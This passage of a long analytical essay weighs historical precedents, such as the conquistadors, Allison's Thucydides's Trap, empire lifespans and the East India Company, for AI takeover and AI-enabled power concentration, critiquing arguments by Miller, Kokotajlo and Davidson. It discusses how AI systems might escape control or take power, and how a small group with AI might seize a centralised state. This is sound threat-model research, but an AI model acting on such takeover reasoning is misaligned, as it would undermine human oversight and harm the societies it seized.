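Cases and records also survive unevenly, which can bias a list of precedents before anybody chooses from it. Geddes imagines a military innovation that sixteenth-century states had to adopt to avoid being conquered. A researcher who randomly sampled the states that existed in the eighteenth century would find that they all had the innovation and could learn nothing about its importance, because the states without it had disappeared. *Archives and Inference*, an article on how scholars select and use historical sources, treats the main difficulty as structural, because sources also pass through several stages of selection before a scholar quotes one. Somebody has to write a thing down, somebody has to keep it, and a government may have to release it.

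Gaps in the historical record of seizures of power can distort it in either direction. Officers who discuss a coup and decide against it may leave no trace, so the surviving record probably makes plots look bolder and more successful than they usually are. But a businessman who secretly controlled a government and was never found out would also be missing from the record, which would make hidden control look rarer than it is. There is no general way to tell which error is larger, so nobody has grounds to assume that more archival research would support their own side.

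The choice of historian can also bias an analogy. Almost everyone who compares AI with the past relies on historians rather than original documents, and historians disagree. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, points out that social scientists will find accounts that match their own theories more attractive and convincing, so they can end up testing a theory against a history that already reflects it. A writer who wants to use the conquest of Mexico to show what a few clever outsiders can do will prefer a historian who stresses Spanish tactics to one who stresses smallpox and local allies.

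*The Problem of History Revisited*, an essay on the political economy blog Broadstreet, observes that scholars still often cite Lustick's article mainly to acknowledge the problem before moving on. In the essay's example, scholars once saw a striking likeness between feudalism in ancient China and in medieval Europe, until closer study suggested that China had not been feudal, and then that Europe hadn't been either. Some historians now accept the term for Europe again if it is carefully defined. An argument based on the likeness would have seemed right or wrong depending on which decade's books it relied on. The essay's author admits to having made these mistakes too, and quotes the sociologist John Goldthorpe's complaint that historical sociologists enjoyed playing "pick-and-mix" in "history's sweetshop".

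### How a precedent comes to mind

People can also start from a precedent rather than a conclusion, when one comes to mind for a bad reason and they accept the conclusion it suggests.

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed that irrelevant similarities to familiar cases can influence people's judgments. In a study of American football, fourteen sportswriters and eighteen college coaches rated imaginary college players higher when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. Gilovich also gave 42 political science students an imaginary international crisis in which a small country faced an aggressive neighbour. Some versions contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees escaping in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others contained reminders of Vietnam,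 with refugees in small boats and a briefing in a hall named after Dean Rusk, the secretary of state during that war. These details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students given the reminders of the Second World War were more willing to intervene.

The experiment suggests that a superficial likeness can influence a judgement without any causal argument. A chief executive who wears a toga to a party, or names his company after a Roman god, may remind people of Caesar, though neither affects whether his staff would obey an unlawful order. But the samples were small, and students deciding about an invented country have no advisers to argue with and nothing to lose. The experiment also doesn't show anyone searching for a convenient precedent, since Gilovich supplied the cues.

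The defence analyst Jeffrey Record considers Munich and Vietnam perhaps the two most influential precedents in American foreign policy since 1945. People cite the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, as a reason to confront aggressors early, and they cite Vietnam as a reason to stay out. A politician who has already decided can nearly always use one or the other, so one might suspect that analogies only justify decisions without influencing them.

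Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines whether American officials used analogies to make their 1965 decisions to escalate the war in Vietnam, or only to justify them. Khong used interviews and newly declassified documents, which show what officials said to one another as well as what they told the public. He concludes that the analogies served both purposes, and that three of them (Korea, Munich and the 1954 French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam) can account for the American choices. Korea was especially important. It suggested that American troops could save a southern ally from a northern attack, but also that going too far could bring in China, which had entered the Korean War when American forces advanced towards its border. A review that the publisher quotes finds Khong most convincing on how officials rejected options.

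One official, George Ball, argued against escalation by comparing the American position with that of the French, and events largely bore him out. To say that Johnson's other advisers should have known that Dien Bien Phu was the right analogy is also to judge them with knowledge of the outcome. But they can fairly be criticised for not testing the Korea analogy hard enough at the time, for example by asking whether South Vietnam's government had the local support that South Korea's had.

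If, as Khong found, officials use analogies to decide which options to discard, a badly chosen analogy can distort the decision as well as mislead the audience. Officials may reject an option because of a precedent that came to mind by accident, before anyone has argued for that option.

### Thucydides's Trap

The choice of precedents is hardest to judge when a scholar has tried to count the cases. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Destined for War* (2017) that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He calls this Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta. Allison lists sixteen such rivalries over about five hundred years, twelve of which he finds ended in war. The exceptions are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain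 and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union, and Germany's rise within Europe since the 1990s. Allison wrote about China and the United States, but his question also matters for AI because Davidson's argument that one country might outgrow the rest depends partly on whether its rivals would fight to prevent it.

Allison states a definition, names every case and includes four that didn't end in war, which is far better practice than telling one vivid story. He therefore doesn't choose cases by their outcome, at least not openly. Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan in a 2020 book, object to how he chose and classified the cases.

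Allison's results depend heavily on what counts as a rising power. His list includes Japan's challenge to the United States before 1941, although the American economy was several times larger. It doesn't include Japan's economic rise in the 1970s and 1980s, which many Americans saw as a challenge and which led to nothing worse than trade disputes. Allison presents the First World War as a contest between Britain and a rising Germany, but many historians think that Germany's leaders were more afraid of a rising Russia. On that reading, the case would still count as a war involving a rising power, but Germany would be the threatened power instead of the rising one, which would change any lesson about which side is likely to start the fighting.

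Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino used a stricter definition in a 2009 article on an older academic version of the theory, counting only cases in which one power actually overtook another. They found that such transitions were rare and mostly peaceful, and that wars had caused some of them, which reverses the order in Allison's account. Both results can be true, because a power can cause alarm without overtaking another, but they show how much the answer depends on a definition that someone wrote after learning how the wars turned out.

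Allison answers the charge of picking cases by saying that he set out to include every instance since 1500 in which a rising power challenged a major ruling one, rather than a sample. His project published the list and invited corrections and additions. He agrees that sixteen cases are too few for statisticians to derive laws from, and says he never intended the list for that purpose. He also denies that war is inevitable, and uses the four peaceful cases to look for ways to avoid it.

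If the list were complete, nobody could accuse its compiler of leaving out inconvenient cases. But someone still has to decide which countries' rises amounted to a challenge, and a rise that ended in war is easier to recognise as one. A rise that other countries accommodated may be recorded as ordinary economic growth. The outcome can therefore affect which cases make the list even when the compiler is trying to be fair.

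Twelve of the sixteen cases, or 75%, ended in war. Three of the twelve come from the two world wars, and merging the two that belong to the Second World War gives eleven out of fifteen, or 73%, so double counting hardly changes the result. Portugal and Spain settled their dispute in 1494, outside a strict reading of the period, and dropping their case from the original sixteen raises the figure to 80%. To bring the original 75% down to half, critics would have to find eight more peaceful rises that belong on the list and no more violent ones. That would be difficult, but perhaps not impossible, because Europe alone had half a dozen major powers at a time during those five centuries.

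All sixteen of Allison's cases involve a rising power, so even a complete list of such cases would not show how often great powers fought when none was rising. That rate may have been high, since some of the rivalries lasted for many decades and Europe's great powers were at war with one another much of the time in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. If 70% of comparable rivalries without a rising power had also led to war, Allison's 75% would be a fact about great powers in general, and the likelihood ratio would be barely above 1. If the figure were 20%, he would have found something important. The growth research that Geddes criticised had the opposite gap, since it left out countries that grew slowly, but in both cases we would need the missing cases to distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

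Allison's 75% figure is reasonable evidence that times when a rival is rising are dangerous, but weak evidence that the rise causes the danger. Treating it as the probability of war over AI would be a mistake.

### A catalogue of precedents for superintelligence

In *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, the economist James Miller describes thirteen ways a superintelligent AI might go wrong and pairs each with episodes in which something similar has already done serious harm. He is open about collecting only this kind of case. His subject is AI systems that escape human control, but most of his precedents for takeover are small groups of people who gained power over larger ones. They include the Normans in England, the Bolsheviks in Petrograd and the Manchu conquest of China, along with individuals such as Bismarck and Lee Kuan Yew. He also uses cancer, prions and the rats that people accidentally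 brought to islands.

Miller wants to answer people who dismiss the danger as a fantasy because superintelligence has never existed. A single clear case of a small group taking over a large society is enough for that, so he doesn't need a balanced list. A commenter on the essay called it a "go-to reference" for when people ask how an AI could take over. That question is about mechanisms, and Geddes would agree that selected cases are a good place to find them. For example, the Bolsheviks quietly occupied telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations, and someone planning defences against a coup could learn from that.

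But Miller also makes claims about frequency. He writes that history "often shows" the stronger party dictating the future, and says in his conclusion that this has happened "again and again". His catalogue can't support these claims, because he collected it by looking for cases that fit. He hasn't counted the strong newcomers who lost, or the much larger number who came to an arrangement with the people already there. He also accepts an army, a protein or a corporate boardroom as a match, which gives him an almost unlimited supply of candidates. Miller says that he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI and couldn't have written it otherwise. Whatever part AI played in finding his cases, anyone can now ask a language model for twenty precedents on either side of a question and get them within a minute. Finding a precedent used to take at least some reading, which limited how many cases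 a person could search through.

Several of Miller's cases would also support the opposite conclusion if described differently. He argues that a more capable newcomer locks in a system that others cannot undo, and his examples include Napoleon and Julius Caesar. Napoleon's enemies removed him twice, and senators murdered Caesar within weeks of his becoming dictator for life. Miller treats the size of the coalition against Napoleon and the resort to assassination against Caesar as signs of how hard such people are to stop. That is fair, but both men were stopped, so they would fit equally well on a list of rulers who lost power.

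Miller's account of Sam Altman has the same ambiguity. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Miller reads this as a preview of an AI too embedded to remove. Yet Altman returned largely because over 90% of the staff threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire them. On that reading, he won because he had the support of hundreds of people whom the company couldn't replace. An executive whose company ran on AI would not need that support, and staff who opposed him could no longer put pressure on him by threatening to resign.

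Early in the essay, Miller lists people who gained power that others found very hard to reverse. Near the end, he lists creations that drifted from their founders' purposes: Mary I of England restored the Catholicism her father had broken with, Harvard stopped being a college for Puritan ministers, and the Franciscans acquired property. He uses this second list to warn that an AI's values might drift from the ones its makers intended, but someone who doubted that any ruler could lock in his values for long could cite all the same examples.

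The essay's purpose is plain from its opening paragraph, so a careful reader won't be misled, but most readers won't correct for it. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter from a CIA text on how analysts think, warns that vivid and concrete details often have more influence than they deserve and that people seldom take the absence of evidence into account. A catalogue of disasters is made up of vivid details, so readers are likely to give it too much weight and overlook what it leaves out.

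Miller accepts part of this criticism, agreeing in the comments that the article "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses". Including them would improve it, particularly for readers who want to know what a defence requires. But if he also chose those cases for being memorable, readers still wouldn't know how often a defence succeeds.

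## Conquests and empires

Several of Miller's precedents are conquests by small forces, such as the Normans in England. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) builds a fuller argument on three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, and by 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca Empire with 168 soldiers in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand men, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean after 1506.

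Kokotajlo, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from June 2020, described the view he was arguing against. On that view, a new AI would start in some laboratory with almost no money or weapons, so it would need godlike abilities to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks the conquistadors are counterexamples. His argument has five premises:

1. Three small forces took control of regions with far more people and wealth than they had.
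2. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not by much.
3. The rest of their advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience.
4. They won although they knew little about the places they attacked and kept fighting one another.
5. An AI could have a similar advantage over people.

He concludes that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances, and that this is less implausible than people tend to think. But he says that he isn't a historian, claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and acknowledges that three cases prove nothing about AI.

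The second premise matters because if the conquistadors needed an overwhelming advantage, an AI might need one too. Kokotajlo points out that armoured Spaniards still died in battle and ran short of gunpowder. In the talk he adds that their guns took two minutes to reload, and that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Afonso's enemies also had gunpowder, and sometimes more cannon than he did. But many military historians would say the gap in the Americas was much larger, since the Spaniards had steel, horses and drilled infantry and their opponents had none of these. The Portuguese also had a large advantage at sea, because few ships in the Indian Ocean could carry heavy guns.

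To support the third premise, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country much better. He infers that the Spaniards and Portuguese had experience as well as equipment. They had practised on the Canary Islands and the African coast, and had learned when they could break a promise, whom to take hostage and which local quarrels to exploit. He calls this a guess, and it is a reasonable one, but the 500 warriors would also have lacked a kingdom overseas that might send more men.

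In the talk, he describes conquest as largely a matter of persuading people to obey. A newcomer wins a battle, gains allies, uses them to win the next battle, and eventually becomes the person everyone expects everyone else to obey.

### When people command the AI

Kokotajlo was writing about AI systems that take power for themselves, which the definition of AI-enabled power concentration excludes. In one passage of his post, though, he imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers. If the advisers stay obedient, the same story describes a small group of people taking over with AI.

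In some ways this makes the precedent fit better. Like the conquistadors, a general or chief executive with an AI would be an ambitious person who needed followers, at least at first. But it also weakens two of the premises. Kokotajlo thinks disunity wouldn't stop AI systems because he expects them to coordinate well, and nobody has a similar reason to expect this of people. The advantage in skill also disappears if the other side can consult an equally good AI. It would last only if the group had exclusive access, which is the third of Forethought's risk factors.

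The conquerors did not keep what they won. The Spanish crown took the government of Mexico from Cortés within a few years. Followers of a rival conquistador murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Afonso lost his post to the intrigues of enemies at court. The Spanish king, who had stayed in Europe, ended up with power over Mexico and Peru. These conquests are evidence that a small group can seize a large society, but they give little reason to think the same group will still be in charge twenty years later.

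### Afonso as a prediction

Kokotajlo expected the charge that he had picked convenient cases and rejected it: "Wrong answer: I cherry-picked my case studies." He argues that three enormous successes from one small region within thirty years can't be a coincidence. He also says that he already knew about Cortés and Pizarro, wanted a third example, and predicted that something similar must have happened elsewhere at about that time. He found Afonso after 20 minutes of searching online.

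The prediction deserves some credit because Afonso is evidence against pure luck. If Cortés and Pizarro had simply been lucky, or geniuses, there would be no reason to expect a similar conqueror from a neighbouring kingdom. But anyone who explained the conquests by European ships, or by divisions among Europe's opponents, would also have predicted a conqueror like Afonso, so finding him doesn't favour Kokotajlo's explanation over those.

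Kokotajlo's prediction was also loose. He hadn't said how small the force must be, how much it had to conquer or what would count as a failure, and he stopped looking once he found a success. Afonso had more support from home than the other two and wanted ports, not whole empires, so a stricter prediction might have ruled him out. Suppose that such a search had a 95% chance of finding somebody suitable if Kokotajlo's explanation is right, and an 80% chance if it is wrong. These invented numbers give a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise a person's confidence in the explanation from 50% to 54%.

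The first two cases aren't independent either, since Pizarro probably copied Cortés, as Kokotajlo himself says. A harder test would have been to predict what share of Afonso's attacks succeeded, or how well Pizarro's methods worked for the next Spaniard who tried them with a bigger army.

### Disease

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Old World diseases did much more to destroy the American empires than Spanish skill did. In response, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his conclusion: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." He later read three long history books and withdrew the caveat, saying his original claims had been correct.

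Barnett's objection is strongest for Peru. A few years before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir, and two other sons had fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro captured the winner just after the war ended.

One reply to Barnett is that a force outnumbered 10,000 to one is still outnumbered 1,000 to one after disease kills 90% of its opponents, so most of the puzzle remains. But that reply assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. An epidemic that kills the ruler, his heir and many of his commanders may leave the survivors unable to act together, in which case their numbers hardly matter.

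The order of events in Mexico supports both sides of the argument over how much disease explains the Spanish conquest. Cortés won the Tlaxcalans as allies and took the emperor hostage before smallpox reached the capital, so disease can't explain those successes. But the Aztecs then drove him out of the city, and he lost many men. The epidemic came between that defeat and his successful siege.

Kokotajlo's best evidence is Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war, but Afonso took only ports. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down a whole empire with a small force, and both did so during an epidemic. Three cases can't establish that disease made the difference, but they are a poor reason to drop the caveat that it might have.

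If the caveat holds, the precedent applies to AI only where something has already thrown a society into disorder. AI might cause such disorder itself, for instance by putting much of the population out of work. Barnett thought the more natural lesson was to worry about AI-designed pandemics. But the Spaniards were largely immune to the diseases they carried, whereas a small group of people who released a new one would need a way to protect themselves.

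### Allies

By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, on Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, stresses that the native peoples of Mexico had long been at war with one another. They looked for allies against the strongest local power, and the Spaniards were one more ally.

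Kokotajlo doesn't dispute this, since alliances are part of his own explanation. But the "small force" that defeated the Aztecs was part of an enormous army, most of which had its own reasons for fighting. A small group with AI could copy Cortés only if there were large, discontented and well-armed groups to join it.

It is less clear why the Spaniards ended up in power instead of the Tlaxcalans. Kokotajlo raises this question and thinks cunning is only a small part of the answer. A likely explanation for the rest is that Spain kept sending settlers and soldiers while epidemics kept killing its allies. Kokotajlo describes the conquests as "non-state entities conquering states, so to speak", but thinks the claim to represent a great king may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro an audience. An AI company acting alone would lack that kind of state backing.

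Spanish control was also limited at first. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that the Spaniards didn't speak the local languages, worked through local nobles, and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Cortés reached the top of the existing hierarchy in two years, but the Spaniards took much longer to replace it with their own.

### Expeditions that failed

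Someone at the talk asked whether any conquistadors had failed. Kokotajlo guessed that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He said the same had nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro, and that the Americas had no other empires as large as the ones they conquered. In the post, he had denied that conquistadors failed many times for every success, and said there was no second Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

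Checking this requires a population of cases whose definition ignores how each expedition ended. One reasonable definition takes in every Spanish or Portuguese expedition between 1506 and 1543 that had no more than about 2,000 Europeans and tried to take control of land or a port where other people already ruled. Seventeen of the best-known ones are:

| Expedition | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
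| Afonso, 1507–08 | Hormuz, a port kingdom | Failed: his captains deserted and he withdrew |
| Coutinho and Afonso, 1510 | Calicut, a port kingdom | Failed: Coutinho died in the attack |
| Afonso, 1510 | Goa, a port | Succeeded, after losing the city once |
| Afonso, 1511 | Malacca, a port sultanate | Succeeded |
| Afonso, 1513 | Aden, a fortified port | Failed |
| Afonso, 1515 | Hormuz | Succeeded |
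| Cortés, 1519–21 | Aztec Empire | Succeeded |
| Ponce de León, 1521 | Florida | Failed: he died of a wound |
| Alvarado, from 1524 | Maya kingdoms of highland Guatemala | Succeeded over several years |
| Montejo, 1527–35 | Small Maya states of Yucatán | Failed twice |
| Narváez, 1528 | Florida | Failed: nearly all his men died |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | Inca Empire | Succeeded |
| Almagro, 1535–37 | Chile | Failed: he turned back |
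| Mendoza, 1536–41 | Río de la Plata | Failed: the settlers left Buenos Aires |
| Jiménez de Quesada, 1536–38 | Muisca lands, in modern Colombia | Succeeded |
| De Soto, 1539–43 | South-eastern North America | Failed: about half his men died |
| Coronado, 1540–42 | Pueblo towns and the Great Plains | Failed: he found no gold and went home |

Seven of the seventeen (41%) succeeded, but this isn't a base rate, because the list is incomplete and fame affects who is on it. A fuller list would include the quick conquest of Cuba, which began in 1511, but also the attempts of Alonso de Ojeda and Diego de Nicuesa on the mainland, in which most of their men died. Failure would not be rare on any plausible fuller list.

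Afonso himself had three successes and three failures. His failure at Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, damages the argument most, because Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan by 1513. That year, Afonso's scaling ladders broke under the weight of his men at the city's walls, and he had to sail away. The plan was to shut everyone else out of the trade, but the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea route for long.

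Hernando de Soto's expedition to North America is the closest thing to a test of the third premise. De Soto was with Pizarro at the capture of the Inca emperor, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo considers important. He took about 600 men and over 200 horses, a much larger force than Pizarro's, and he too seized local rulers as hostages. Four years later he and about half his men were dead, and the survivors had conquered nothing. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, did even worse. He led roughly 300 men inland in Florida, and four of them reached Mexico.

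The societies the Spanish attacked varied much more than the expeditions' equipment and experience did. In Mexico and Peru, officials went on obeying a captured ruler, and whoever held the capital could collect the tribute. In Florida, a captured chief controlled some villages, but neighboring chiefs owed him nothing. This pattern fits most of the table, but it is suspiciously easy to see once one knows the results. The Maya were divided into several rival states in both Yucatán and Guatemala, yet Montejo failed in Yucatán and Alvarado succeeded in Guatemala.

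Kokotajlo could fairly reply that only attacks on empires should count, because nobody can conquer an empire where there isn't one. By that definition, the Spaniards succeeded both times they tried to conquer an empire in the Americas. But attacks on empires in Asia would also count, and there the Portuguese conquered none of the great land empires and lost to Chinese fleets in 1521 and 1522.

Seven successes are more than enough to support the claim that such conquests are possible, but the failures weaken the explanation that skill and somewhat better equipment were enough. If they were, De Soto should have done well. The alternative explanation is that a small group can take over a society that is already centralised, because it only has to take control at the top. A modern state whose army and civil service depended on a few AI systems would then resemble Peru more than Florida. This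 idea comes from the same seventeen cases, so it would need testing on others. The failures are also less reassuring than their number suggests, because Spain kept Mexico and Peru despite losing the armies of Narváez and De Soto.

### How long empires lasted

A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk asked why no conqueror had ever built a world empire if every victory brings more allies for the next. One answer was that nobody owns all the world's money either, although having money makes it easier to get more. Communication gets harder with distance, and a people may become less united once its enemies are weak and far away. Another commenter estimated that large premodern empires stopped growing at about 60 million people, and that the Mongols reached about 110 million and split within a generation.

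In the 1970s, the political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled more systematic data on the size and dates of empires. Arbesman (2011) used these data in *The Life-Spans of Empires* to study 41 empires from between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, which lasted about 220 years on average. He found that an empire's chance of collapsing didn't depend on its age, so a 400-year-old empire was as likely to fall in the next decade as a new one.

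Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and half of them lasted more than 210. The chance of surviving for at least t years closely followed

P(T ≥ t) = e^(−t/298)

which amounts to a risk of about 0.34% a year, at any age. By this formula about 3.5% of empires would last a thousand years. Ciliberti checked the fit with a standard statistical test and found no significant departure from the formula, but that test is too lenient when the average comes from the same data.

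An article on the website Resilience describes another study with a different result. Researchers used two datasets of states and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first two centuries and then stayed high.

Although the results disagree, neither suggests that history contains a group of locked-in empires. If some regimes became entrenched as they aged, the risk of collapse would fall with age. It would also fall if a few regimes were very durable from the start, because the fragile ones would disappear early and leave the durable ones behind. Arbesman and Ciliberti found a constant risk, and the study of states found a rising one. A handful of locked-in empires could still escape notice in samples of this size.

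These results depend on what counts as one empire. Ciliberti's data treat Rome and Byzantium as a single empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. Researchers also choose cases for such datasets in questionable ways. *The Imperial Curve of Large Polities*, another study of how states grow and shrink, reports choosing 46 societies partly by intuition, looking for ones whose size could be reconstructed.

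Ciliberti also tracked the size of empires over time by counting the modern countries each one covered. This measure is crude, since China counts once and the Balkans several times. On average, empires started at about two-thirds of their greatest size and were still large when they collapsed. Those that lasted less than three centuries typically grew, stopped growing, and then ended without shrinking. A ruler at the height of his power may therefore see no sign that his power is about to end.

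To explain the growth, Ciliberti assumes that an empire of size X expands along its borders while neighbours push back. Averaged over all empires, this gives

dX/dt = αX(1 − γX)

where α is the growth rate without opposition, about 1.1% a year, and 1/γ is the size at which growth stops, about eight modern countries. Rivals stop the growth in this model because each empire's neighbours are, on average, as large as it is. The model can't say what would happen if one state pulled far ahead of all the others.

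### Distance, succession and rivals

A letter from Lisbon took about half a year to reach Goa, so a governor in India had to act without instructions. Slow communication also let Cortés conquer an empire while his superiors were trying to arrest him. Fast communication makes distant subordinates much easier to control, but it hasn't been enough to preserve an empire. Britain had its round-the-world telegraph line by 1902 and lost most of its colonies within the next 65 years.

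Empires also have to survive the deaths of their rulers. *Here today, gone tomorrow?* (Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg) found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, which makes the average reign about 14 years. If rulers elsewhere lasted about as long, an empire with an average life of 298 years would have had around twenty of them. Alexander's empire broke up after its first succession, but most empires evidently survived many. A small group that seized power with AI would also have to hand it on, unless it found a way for its AI systems to carry on without an heir.

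Rivals were probably the most persistent limit, because they could learn. The Mapuche of Chile had learned to beat Spanish cavalry by the end of 1553, 21 years after Pizarro arrived in Peru, and they remained independent for centuries. The Dutch brought ships as good as Portugal's to the Indian Ocean and took Malacca from the Portuguese in 1641.

None of this proves that a world empire is impossible. Most of the 168 empires never had the chance to form one, because their rulers didn't know that most of the world existed. Perhaps half a dozen states could have tried, all since 1500, and they all had rivals with similar technology.

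### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In Davidson's essay for Forethought, the leading country outgrows its rivals without fighting them, because growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. The size of its lead depends on how fast output doubles. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both are growing at 3% a year. The leader is about 14 years ahead. If it stays 14 years ahead until output doubles every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, and its economy will be 128 times as large as the other's.

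To argue that the United States could pass half of world output, the share he thinks a country needs, Davidson takes Britain's share as rising from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and calls this its growth during the industrial revolution. But more than half of those four centuries came before the industrial revolution. The economic historian Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* makes it possible to separate the two periods:

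| Year | United Kingdom's share of world output | United States' share |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| 1870 | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| 1913 | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | 27.3% |

Britain's share had already grown two and a half times by 1700, when it had almost no factories. Multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by Davidson's factor of eight gives the United States a share of about 73%. The equivalent factor for Britain between 1700 and 1870 is about 3.4, which would give the United States 53%. Between 1820 and 1870 the factor is 1.8, which would give it 38%. The industrial revolution began between 1700 and 1820, so the British precedent puts the United States around the 50% that Davidson needs, and quite possibly below it.

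Even this is too precise for the data. Broadberry, in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, notes that Maddison's figures for the years before 1870 contain a large amount of "guesstimation". There is also little reason to expect AI to raise a country's share by the same factor as steam and cotton did, because AI could supply the workers as well as the machines.

The later rows of the table show that the American economy was almost as large as Britain's by 1870 and more than twice as large by 1913. Britain had tried to prevent this by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and built similar machines in Rhode Island from memory. Davidson already considers the spread of technology the best objection to his argument, and the British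 case strengthens that objection.

Kokotajlo disagreed in a discussion of the Forethought essay, arguing that people copy technology at a human pace, so if AI made the leader's progress a hundred times faster, the copies would be obsolete before anyone had finished them. Davidson replied that the followers would have AI to help them copy. Both may be right, because the leader's advantage depends on how long copying takes compared with how long the economy takes to double. A five-year delay puts the leader 16% ahead if both economies grow at 3% a year, but gives it 32 times the follower's output if both double every year. Slater's work took a few years, which was fast enough in the eighteenth century but might be too slow in an economy run by robots.

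No country can make everything it needs. A leading country that suddenly stopped trading would have to reinvent things like the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson thinks it might accept the loss if growth were fast enough to make up for it within weeks, or might reduce its trade gradually. He also considers whether the winners would turn on one another. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresee this might refuse to start. He doubts this fear would stop a single country, because its government could prevent part of its economy from breaking away.

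A large economy doesn't automatically give a country power over others, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute, pointed out to Davidson. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson replies that such a large economic lead would bring a technological lead, which might eventually let the leader disable those weapons. But the leader would then have to defeat its rivals' defences, and the main attraction of outgrowing them was that it wouldn't have to attack anyone.

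Davidson also describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If one country were far ahead when it became possible to collect the rest, it could claim most of it, leaving little for countries that later caught up in technology. This is more like the European seizure of the Americas than Britain's industrial growth, except that there would be no inhabitants to resist.

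An appendix to the Forethought essay discusses whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and would then have to use that AI to build factories and robots before a competitor caught up. If it started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled this every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion that everybody else owns. Davidson considers this unlikely because he estimates that the doubling time soon after human-level AI would be closer to a year. He later said that AI might improve enough by then to make it more plausible. The company would also have to keep its own government from stepping in while it acquired more industrial power than any state.

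## Chartered companies and industrial monopolies

The English East India Company is the best-known precedent for a company that acquires the powers of a state. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia, and two centuries later it governed much of India with an army larger than England's. In 2026 several writers compared it with AI companies and drew contradictory lessons.

### How a trading company came to govern

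The voyage from Europe to Asia took about five months, so European rulers couldn't direct wars there. They also didn't want to pay for them, so they let trading companies fight and negotiate for themselves. In *Outsourcing Empire*, Phillips and Sharman call these firms company-states, meaning for-profit businesses whose charters let them wage war, make peace and govern. The East India Company shows how much power such a firm could gain, but it is little evidence of how much they usually gained, because most chartered companies never ruled a large population.

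*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (Srivastava, 2022) describes how the Company received its powers in stages. The founding charter let it make laws, punish offenders and license trade. In 1661 it gained the right to raise its own forces and to make peace with non-Christian rulers. It took control of Bombay in 1669, and by 1677 it could mint money.

These privileges were insecure. Bogart (2014) finds that seventeenth-century governments often extracted money from the Company and backed attacks on its monopoly, and that the Company had to share its profits after the revolution of 1688. The state was clearly the stronger party at this stage.

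The politician Thomas Macaulay remarked in 1833 that it was strange for a society of traders to govern an empire. *The Company-State* (Stern, 2011) quotes him but argues that the East India Company had been a kind of government since the seventeenth century. The directors' own letters support Stern, because they show that the directors wanted to govern about seventy years before they had the means. In 1689 they told their officials in Bombay that revenue "must make us a nation in India".

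The East India Company gained power and tax revenue in Bengal while the Mughal Empire was breaking up and Britain and France were fighting each other in India as well as in Europe. In 1756 the nawab, Bengal's ruler, attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city and defeated the nawab at Plassey in 1757, after conspiring with some of the nawab's own commanders. In 1765 the Company obtained the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes, from the Mughal emperor. Srivastava puts the number of new taxpayers at 10 million, twice the population of England.

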